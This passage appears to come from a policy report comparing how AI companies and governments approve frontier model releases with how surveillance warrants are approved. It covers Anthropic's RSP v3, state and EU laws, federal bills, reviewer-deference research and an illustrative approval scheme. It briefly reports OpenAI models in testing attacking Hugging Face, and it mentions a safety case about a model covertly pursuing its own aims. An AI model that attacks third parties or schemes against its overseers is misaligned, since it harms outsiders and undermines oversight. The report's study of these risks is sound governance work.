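The most controversial change in version 3 concerns pausing. Anthropic used to promise publicly that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the two approvers were supposed to hold the model back. Now Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify the risks, and it promises to delay only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Since April the policy has also made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should. The approvers therefore have more discretion, and no additional person checks how they use it.

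Williams and Freund set out the arguments for and against the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. They were negative at first but became more positive after studying it. One argument in its favour is that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed them, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Risk Reports also explain why the company went ahead, and they cover internal models, which no other frontier company does in a structured way.

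The old thresholds were also hard to apply. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this, but conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The rewrite has not solved this problem, since Anthropic has already redefined the new threshold for automated research twice and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

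Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and they doubt that Anthropic would provoke the same reaction by admitting to high risk in a report. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. But the old promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections.

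Some people lost trust in Anthropic because of the change. They complained that the company had made its promise to pause look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

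Anthropic answers the charge about pausing in the policy itself. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, and Williams and Freund largely accept it, but a company that simply wanted to keep up would make the same argument. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. The chief executive who weighs the risks of automated research is therefore also responsible for a business plan that depends on it.

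The competition argument explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone, but not why the same two people should decide whether to continue. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval for any deployment above a certain capability level, which they expect would be a relatively small burden. Anthropic could have adopted that rule when it announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

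## Laws on company approval chains and proposals for an outside approver

Legislators in California, New York and the EU have mostly let AI companies choose their own approvers. Companies have to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, and they can face penalties if they ignore their own procedures. Some members of the US Congress want to let the federal government block a model that a company has decided to release.

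### California: a company must follow the procedure it publishes

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year and it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It also has to describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these procedures. The law does not specify who makes the decision, set a minimum rank or require a board vote, so a company could comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone after reading a summary.

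California requires companies to describe their sign-off chain but does not prescribe one. A company that departs from its description breaks the law. If its framework requires the chief scientist's approval and it releases a model without that approval, the state's attorney general can sue. A promise that "senior leadership" will review a model is much harder to break, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. OpenAI's wording that a model "may be approved" for internal use is an example of such vagueness. A company can also change its approver if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

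The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer. A single fine would have little effect on such a company, though the publicity might worry it more.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks a way to report concerns anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. Few other parts of the law require specific information to reach the board, but the reports may arrive long after a release.

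Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance. It found that the law aligned with them only partially or vaguely, and questioned whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. Disclosure lets outsiders see that a company's approval chain is weak, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to make the company strengthen it.

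### New York: similar duties, higher fines for repeat violations

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the resulting amendment in March 2026.

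The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the attorney general will share enforcement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An office that works on this full time may be better at spotting a vague or misleading framework than an attorney general with many other responsibilities.

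New York also lets the company choose the approver. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have done much the same. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's frameworks would have covered internal governance and decisions about internal use, closely tracking the state laws.

### Europe: an executive who does not run research

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more specific about who should be responsible. Companies that sign it have to allocate responsibility for serious risks across the organisation. The Code presumes that they have done so properly if they make these arrangements:

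- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work. That person must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or someone in a similar position checks whether the arrangements work, with outside help where appropriate.

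The third arrangement addresses a conflict of interest that the American state laws do not cover. OpenAI would struggle to meet the Code's test if it relied on its vice president of research and safety for the monitoring.

These arrangements are one recognised way to comply, and none gives anyone a veto over a particular model. The Code does not specify the rank of the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable, or require a board vote. Signatories must give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy of their framework, so it may see details of the sign-off chain that the public does not.

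The Code is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. For a large company, the maximum fine is far more than either American state could demand for a single violation. Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show its compliance another way.

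### How four other companies describe their approvers

These laws let companies choose who decides, and companies set this out in their own frameworks. The table compares the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

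| Company | Who decides | What triggers escalation | Independent reviewer | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body; which one is left open | The model reaches a capability threshold. This covers public release and, for automated AI research, large-scale internal use | May consult outside experts; silent on any outside approval | Silent |
| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Early tests suggest a dangerous capability, which leads to deeper testing | Outside experts join deeper tests where appropriate; internal audit and the board oversee the framework | Silent on urgent approvals; promises to pause if it cannot mitigate a risk |
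| Meta | "A leadership team", with no members named | Residual risk. High risk rules out release, and critical risk stops development | Reviewers from several disciplines inside the company, as needed; silent on any outside approval | Silent |
| xAI | Silent on who approves a release; plans a "risk owner" for each main danger | Silent on escalation; release depends partly on test scores | May share unredacted information with outside testers or government agencies | May shut a system down in an emergency; silent on urgent approvals |

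Microsoft's framework is the clearest of the four. Before Microsoft can release a model with a dangerous capability, its executive officers receive a written case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. But Microsoft, like OpenAI, sets no minimum rank for a delegate.

Google DeepMind's governance body does more than advise, because it must find a safety case adequate before release. The framework does not specify who sits on the body for a given decision, so outsiders cannot tell how independent it is. Meta's leaders are not supposed to release a high-risk model at all, which is an advantage of its rule but makes it depend heavily on whoever assigns the risk level. xAI's test scores depend similarly on the people who design the tests.

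None of the four requires a board vote, or a more senior approver as a model becomes more dangerous. Their emergency measures restrict a model rather than speed up its release. Leaving out an urgent approval route is reasonable, because a product launch can usually wait. There may be exceptions, such as a model that defenders need quickly to find security flaws before attackers do. A company without a written route would then have to improvise.

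### Federal review that is voluntary on paper

The US government already reviews some models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the post argues that leading companies will have no real choice about taking part.

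Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Officials changed the launch without needing a formal veto.

In July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the review process among the open questions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, whereas the public can read a company's framework, even if it is vague about its approver. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's framework "voluntary" in name only. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish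 which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

A White House body called the SI Force has since asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

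The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It comes closest to the British rule that surveillance cannot start until a judge approves it. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as formalising what the administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only bipartisan bill among the three proposals.

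The SAFE AI Act also applies earlier in development than the other two. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require the company to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face.

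Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It has no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verification organisations to assess models. Under the July version, a company became a frontier developer as soon as it started training a model that would use more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That version also gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and created a public register of large developers, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The post argued that the government would be able to see a lot but act only on large events.

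Hashim and colleagues report no decision deadline for any of the three proposals, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each one works.

| Proposal | Trigger | Approver | Time limit | If the approver does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review | Release of a "covered frontier model" to trusted partners | None in law; the government gets early access | Up to 30 days | The company can legally go ahead, but may fear retaliation |
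| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The federal government, drawing on independent verification organisations | None reported | The company has to wait, unless the bill treats silence as consent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block | None reported | A model that has passed its tests can probably go ahead |
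| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation of an advanced model | Independent organisations assess; the government can block | None reported | The company can probably go ahead |

The default matters because regulators are often slow. If a developer must wait for a response, an understaffed regulator can hold up the release, but if the developer can proceed without one, the public may be exposed to a model the regulator hasn't finished reviewing. A framework proposed in June 2026, separate from these three bills, let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It required CAISI to evaluate a model before release but gave it no power to block one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that such a requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

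The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

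### The case for an outside approver

Government reviewers have a kind of independence that no employee of an AI company has, including a chief scientist or a Responsible Scaling Officer, because they do not lose a bonus when a launch is delayed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception." Maloy made a more modest case, that companies should show they have done the necessary work and have outsiders check it.

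A separate argument for an outside approver is legitimacy, since a catastrophic mistake would harm people who never agreed to the risk and had no say in who approved it. If a government is the approver, they can at least vote it out. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They welcomed the companies' voluntary disclosures but pointed out that the companies decide what to disclose. They also wanted mandatory independent audits.

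*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supports placing independent monitors inside every AI company. OpenAI has already invited monitors in. A legal duty to accept them would cover unwilling companies and stop any company from ending the arrangement when the monitors became inconvenient.

An outside approver can also hold every company to one standard, which would partly answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. If the same regulator can stop all of them, a cautious company loses less ground, at least to its American rivals.

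### Delay, expertise and political misuse

Stratfor argues that federal limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. The amount of harm depends on the time limit. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, the 90 days in the earlier draft were longer than a product cycle, and 30 days is an improvement. A month's delay seems tolerable for a model that might help people attack critical systems, but a licensing rule with no deadline could do much more harm.

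A review before release can also come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so requiring a licence to sell them would not have prevented the attack. The SAFE AI Act is better designed than MONITOR here, because its evaluators would already be inside the company and would test models before internal use. Whether they would have looked at a hacking test in July depends on how the Act's final text defines deployment.

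Giving an outside approver enough expertise is harder than setting a deadline for its review. Developers know their models best and can pay more than the government for people who understand them. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has specialist staff, ran out of time to finish one of its tests on Astra before the release. Private verification organisations could bring in more experts, but an auditor who wants repeat business may go easy on a client. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to guard against this by having Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent.

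The most serious objection is that a government that can block a model for being dangerous can also block one for political reasons, to punish a company or reward its rival. The Brennan Center (2026) wrote that a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, imposed in June, may have been a preview of how the administration's regulation would work. The government also has its own interest in these models because its agencies want to use them.

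The choice of regulator could make this worse. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the under secretary in charge without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another blog post, notes that the Senate confirms every other under secretary at the department. According to the post, this was probably a drafting accident, but it would have left one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world dependent on a single cabinet member, whereas Britain's Judicial Commissioners have more protection from ministers.

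These dangers are a better argument against the current unpublished review than against a licensing law, because a statute can set public criteria, require written reasons and let a company appeal to a court. American courts might require some of this anyway. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a brief, fixed period and bear the burden of proving in court that a ban is justified. Judges have not settled whether releasing an AI model is protected speech. If they decide it is, they would probably strike down a licensing law that let officials delay a model indefinitely by not answering.

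## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Police forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies all ask an approver to decide from papers someone else has prepared, usually someone who wants to go ahead. They differ most in what happens as the stakes rise. Surveillance law usually requires a more senior or more independent approver, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly ask the same executives to review more evidence.

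In the American column of the table, "wiretaps" means individual orders under FISA, and "searches" means FBI searches for Americans in data the government already holds.

| | Britain | United States | Australia (phone data) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the approval level | More intrusive methods; sensitive targets or material | Wiretapping; searches for politicians or journalists | Reading stored messages; looking for a journalist's source | For releases, nothing | Relying heavily on comparison with competitors |
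| Who approves | From a superintendent up to a minister and a judge | Attorney General and a judge for wiretaps; FBI lawyer or deputy director for searches | An officer in the same agency; a judge, magistrate or tribunal member at the higher level | Chief executive or delegate for releases; three leaders with vetoes for training runs, under the September guidelines | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust at the higher level |
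| Independence | High for judges and IPCO officials; low inside a police force | High for judges; low for searches | Low, except at the higher level | Low, since all are insiders | Low for the two executives; higher for the trust |
| What the approver sees | The applicant's file, plus answers to any questions | An application based on the case agent's facts | The applicant's request, sometimes with very little detail | Staff reports on tests and safeguards; a dissent report for training runs | A Risk Report and colleagues' criticism of it |
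| Urgent route | Lower rank, or a judge only afterwards | Attorney General acts first and applies to the court within seven days; searches can skip approval if life is at risk | No spoken approvals, in the Ombudsman's view, though some police used them | A fast track for responding to new dangers, not for releases | Internal use can start between reports, with an explanation in the next one |
| Inspection afterwards | IPCO reads a selection of files | Justice Department reviewers and the Inspector General | The Ombudsman samples records every year | Four outside organisations, announced in November 2026 | An outside firm checks procedures about once a year; the trust can request outside reviews |
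| If the approval was wrong | A judge can quash an urgent approval and order the material destroyed | The government generally cannot use what it collected in a failed emergency | The Ombudsman makes recommendations, which police can reject | The board can reverse a decision; possible fines under Californian and EU law | Possible fines under Californian and EU law |

### Wrong labels and one-sided files

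The applicant usually decides what kind of request they are making, and that determines who must approve it. FBI staff labelled some Americans as foreigners, Australian police did not notice that they needed a warrant for a journalist's records, and OpenAI treated its hacking tests as less risky than training. In each case a stricter safeguard existed, but nobody applied it. Requiring a more senior approver under that safeguard would not have helped, because the request would still have gone to someone else. Mislabelled requests also make compliance look better than it is, since they are missing from the group that reviewers check most closely.

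Applicants can classify a doubtful case correctly if they stop to think about it. In 2024 someone anonymously called a journalist to report the location of an explosive device, and British investigators wanted the journalist's incoming call records. The caller might have been a journalist's source or a criminal passing on a warning. IPCO thought the caller should count as a source, so the case was treated as sensitive and the request went to a Judicial Commissioner for one extra review. The Commissioner approved it.

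Even the right approver can judge a request only on the information provided. The FBI left important facts about Carter Page out of its applications, MI5 gave ministers incorrect assurances about its computer system, and Anthropic's approvers probably relied on a partly wrong description of its filters. This can happen without dishonesty, because applicants who believe in their case are likely to look harder for facts that support it and may not know about a fault in their own safeguards.

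### Copied reasons, hurried checks and forgotten ratification

Applicants and approvers often reuse old reasons. The appendix to *Unwarranted Warrants?* reproduces "form" affidavits from Utah, including one for taking blood from suspected drunk drivers. A reader cannot tell from a standard paragraph whether anyone thought about the particular driver, although identical wording does not prove carelessness, since many of these cases are alike. The same doubt arose when an Australian watchdog relied on one set of reasons for eight authorisations in a row.

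AI companies write far fewer files, but they can reuse reasoning too. OpenAI can rely on an existing Safeguards Report for a new release, so someone has to judge whether the old reasoning still applies. AI could also make copied reasoning harder to spot, because it can write a new-sounding justification for every case. In 2024 IPCO decided that its oversight should cover AI tools that help public authorities prepare applications.

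People with too many cases have to ration their attention. Many hospitals, for example, require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 publications on how well nurses follow this rule. In the observational studies it cites, nurses carried out the required check for between about half and almost all doses. Some nurses deliberately skipped it when they were short of time and thought the risk was low, or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. That may be reasonable on a busy shift, but it lets the person under pressure decide which cases get the safeguard.

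Ratification fails for the simpler reason that once an urgent operation is over, the people who ran it have what they wanted and little reason to go back for approval. In one urgent British case, nobody sought a judge's approval afterwards, and police in Canberra prepared retrospective paperwork only for the phone searches that had worked. AI companies have few ratification duties. The closest is Anthropic's duty to explain early internal use in its next Risk Report, which could come months later.

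### How much a second and third reviewer add

Organisations often respond to a failure by adding another reviewer. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) starts from the idea that people adjust their effort according to how reliable they think the other checks are. This differs from the traditional engineering view the paper describes, in which safety rises in direct proportion to the number of backups.

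Suppose three reviewers look at a flawed application in turn, and each has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

Now suppose that the second and third reviewers accept the earlier approval without a fresh look in 80% of cases. In the other 20% they examine the application properly and still miss the flaw half the time. Each of them therefore misses it with a probability of 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, and the chance that all three miss it is:

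0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, or 40.5%

The first reviewer alone would have missed the flaw 50% of the time, so the two extra signatures add little. One reviewer who caught 60% of flaws would do about as well as all three. The 80% figure is an assumption, chosen to show how quickly deference reduces the benefit of extra reviewers.

Experts defer to each other to some extent. In a field experiment, 247 faculty members at seven American medical schools reviewed research proposals and saw scores that appeared to come from other reviewers but that the experimenters had made up. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. Changing your mind after hearing from a colleague is often sensible, but these scores contained no real information about the proposals.

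An experiment on code review had a more encouraging result. Showing some participants an existing comment about a bug before they looked for others made no difference for three of the four bugs tested. However, a comment about a problem may make reviewers more alert, while an earlier approval suggests there is nothing to find.

Sharing a task can also make people try less hard. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched for failures in an automated system. Those who shared the job and did not expect feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the team's combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

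The results from hospitals are mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, a reduction of about 29%. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught half of the errors that the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5.

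Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies of double-checking. One found a significant benefit, one found none, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks. The benefit is hard to measure partly because many studies count a check as done if there is a record of it, even if the second nurse simply agreed with the first. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A junior member of a company's safety team who reviews a vice president's proposal is in a similar position.

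Watson and Sides report in *Check Mate* that confidence in these checks remains high across hazardous industries despite the lack of evidence for them. IPCO shares some of this confidence. British investigators are supposed to follow a series of peer reviews when they trace an internet address to a person or a home, and IPCO believes these reviews can greatly reduce or eliminate the risk of a serious error "when applied diligently". The condition matters because a colleague who only glances at the address adds very little.

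None of this research involved surveillance warrants or AI model releases. It gives good reason to doubt that three signatures amount to three independent reviews, but it cannot show how often a chief scientist would defer to the head of safety.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the loss of effort disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. Each then did about as well as someone working alone, and the team outperformed a single person. A signature alone does not have this effect, because the signer gets no feedback unless someone later checks the decision.

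Accountability can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Participants who were held accountable sometimes emphasised information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An approver who answers to a chief executive might similarly play down an awkward test result, so it matters who holds the approver accountable as well as how strictly they do so.

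Researchers who study judgment generally doubt that it helps to hold people responsible for results, and prefer to make them justify how they reached a decision. OpenAI's September guidelines include both approaches. Performance reviews would count incidents against the leaders of a run, while the dissent report would force the training team to defend its reasoning before the run starts. If the research is a good guide, the dissent report is more promising.

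Neither is guaranteed to work. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which considers calls for more accountability after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, warns that accountability is "no panacea". It argues that any such reform would need carefully controlled field trials to check that the benefits outweigh the side effects.

### What a refusal rate of 0.2% can hide

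To give approvers useful feedback, someone has to know how many bad requests they let through. The refusal rate does not provide this. Suppose an approver receives 1,000 applications and refuses two of them, a rate of 0.2%. Britain's Judicial Commissioners refused almost exactly this share in 2024. At least two very different reviewers could have produced the figure:

| | Perfect reviewer | Poor reviewer |
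|---|---|---|
| Bad applications received | 2 | 20 |
| Share of them caught | 100% | 10% |
| Applications refused | 2 | 2 |
| Bad applications approved | 0 | 18 |

The refusal rate can also change a great deal when the amount of scrutiny probably has not. IPCO's officials and their predecessors rejected 244 communications data applications in 2020 and 65 in 2024, although the number of decisions rose by 44%. The share of applications they sent back for more work fell much less, from about 11% to 9%.

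Between 2020 and 2024, Judicial Commissioners refused none of the 482 renewals of long-running undercover deployments. IPCO's inspection before each renewal may remove the weak cases, or it may encourage the judge to defer to the inspector, and the figures fit both explanations.

Independently re-reviewing a random sample would help to tell the two reviewers in the table apart. Suppose that fresh reviewers, who can recognise every bad application, re-examine 200 of the 998 approved applications. If the original reviewer was perfect, they would find no bad ones. If the original reviewer was poor, they would find three or four on average, with about a 2% chance of finding none. With a sample of 50, that chance would rise to about 39%, so a poor reviewer could easily pass a small check by luck.

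The fresh reviewers also have to be good at spotting bad applications. If they typically caught only half of them, they would find none in the sample of 200 about 15% of the time. They should not know what the original approver decided, or they may defer to that decision. They also need the original records as well as the application.

Existing inspections do some of this, but they use hand-picked samples, which cannot give a reliable error rate. IPCO is building a feature into its warrant system that will let judges flag a warrant for inspectors to examine later. This should help with cases that worried the judge, but it will not reveal bad applications that the judge approved without noticing a problem.

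### Where the comparison with surveillance breaks down

An AI company makes too few major decisions for sampling to reveal much. If one in ten of its approvals were unsound, a reviewer who re-examined ten of them would still find nothing wrong about 35% of the time. But because it makes so few, the company can spend weeks on each decision, which a British judge with ten matters to consider in a day cannot do.

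Approvers get little practice at rare decisions. An experienced superintendent may have considered hundreds of requests to follow a suspect, and can learn from how earlier ones turned out. OpenAI had never released a Critical model before Astra, so its leaders had no comparable decision to learn from.

An AI approver also has a less clear question to answer than a judge does. A judge considering a wiretap applies a legal test such as probable cause. Judges can disagree about the answer, but they have earlier cases to guide them. An AI approver has to predict how people will misuse a model and how it will behave in untested situations. If something goes wrong, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the approver was careless or unlucky.

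Commercial pressure differs from the pressure on the police. An urgent surveillance case usually concerns a particular event, such as an arms sale in the next hour, and the approver does not lose money by refusing. Competition between AI companies has no obvious end, and the approver's own company may lose customers if it delays. Under the British rule against self-inflicted urgency, a launch date a company chose itself would not justify a shortened approval. A rival's launch would be harder to dismiss, since the company did not cause it.

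The evidence about the two fields is also uneven, because much of what outsiders know about approvals at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. More surveillance failures are known, possibly only because more people have checked for them, so the longer list does not show that police approve requests less carefully than AI companies approve models.

Finally, the mistakes differ in how far they spread and whether anyone can undo them. An unjustified wiretap mainly harms the target and the people who talk to them. A court can stop it and sometimes order the recordings destroyed, but cannot restore the lost privacy. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but by then the model may have helped someone attack people who never used it. Approving a release of the weights first and ratifying it later makes no sense, because neither the approver nor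 a court could recall every copy.

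## Matching the approver to the risk: a worked scheme for an AI company

Most published proposals for governing AI companies call for people other than a model's builders to help judge it, but they differ on who should make the final decision.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts a structure that most listed companies use. Managers who build and sell products own the risks they create, risk and legal staff advise and challenge those managers, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. Final responsibility for a model's risks would rest with the executive who runs research or product development. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between executives because that can dilute it. Although the structure is popular, he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. One known weakness is that risk staff may see only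 what managers choose to show them.

Schuett's later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), describes how auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework. These checks matter because pausing a model is so expensive that staff have strong incentives to conclude that its safeguards are adequate. The head of audit would tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. Schuett concedes that senior managers can capture auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

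Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) discuss combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The auditors could examine both how the model behaves and who can override a release decision. Reviews of decision rights cost less than tests of a model. They also stay valid for longer, because companies change their committees less often than attackers find new methods.

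Auditors do not approve anything, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research primer on internal deployment, proposes a separate board that would. An internal team would test the model and write a report. The board, preferably made up of outside experts, would then decide whether staff could use the model, who would get access and for what purpose. According to the primer, such a board may fail if others can overrule or disband it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with the power to stop actions on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run. A fund shared by several companies would pay the supervisor.

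Few companies come close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored nine of 12 companies at 10% or less for board-level oversight. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or the board's risk committee.

An approver also needs to know what a safety case is for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to deploy the model, or whether "internal deployment" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They recommend that reviewers ask which decision a safety case supports and how long it remains valid.

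### Three tiers of risk

The scheme below is an illustration that draws on these proposals and on the surveillance and company cases. No company uses it, and its time limits are judgements that another company might reasonably change. It sorts models into three tiers:

- Routine: the model is clearly below all of the company's capability thresholds.
- Serious: the model could significantly help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage in a way that is already possible.
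- Extreme: the model could cause such damage largely by itself, or create a kind of threat that nobody has dealt with before.

The tier depends on what the model could do without safeguards, so that overestimating the safeguards cannot result in a more junior approver. The approver considers the safeguards when deciding whether to go ahead. To keep the workload manageable, each approval covers a defined group of users and uses, and staff don't need to ask again for anything it covers.

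The chief risk officer's staff choose the tier. They don't run research or products, and only the board can dismiss the chief risk officer or change the officer's pay. This prevents applicants from choosing their own approver, as FBI staff in effect did when they labelled an American as a foreigner. Project teams might still forget to mention a model, so the company's computing system blocks any large job that hasn't been assigned a tier.

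If staff cannot rule out the higher of two tiers, they assign the higher one. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, tightening security before it had confirmed that the model was Critical. But tests are often inconclusive, so this rule could send nearly everything to the board, whose members would then start to skim. Staff therefore have to write down the specific doubt and a test that would settle it. If the test rules out the higher tier, the model moves to the lower one.

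### Who approves what

In the table, "outside team" means reviewers who work inside the company but whom the company does not pay directly and cannot dismiss. Nobody may approve or review their own project.

| Decision | Tier | Approver | Independent reviewer | Evidence required | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Routine | Research director | Safety researcher from another team | Forecast based on smaller models | After 6 months |
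| | Serious | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | Safety case and dissent report | Halfway through the run, or after 3 months |
| | Extreme | Board | Outside team | As for serious, plus simulated attacks on the training environment | After 30 days |
| Internal deployment | Routine | Head of the department using it | Safety researcher from another team | Standard tests; list of users and permissions | After 12 months |
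| | Serious | Chief executive | Chief risk officer | As for routine, plus tests of the monitoring | After 6 months |
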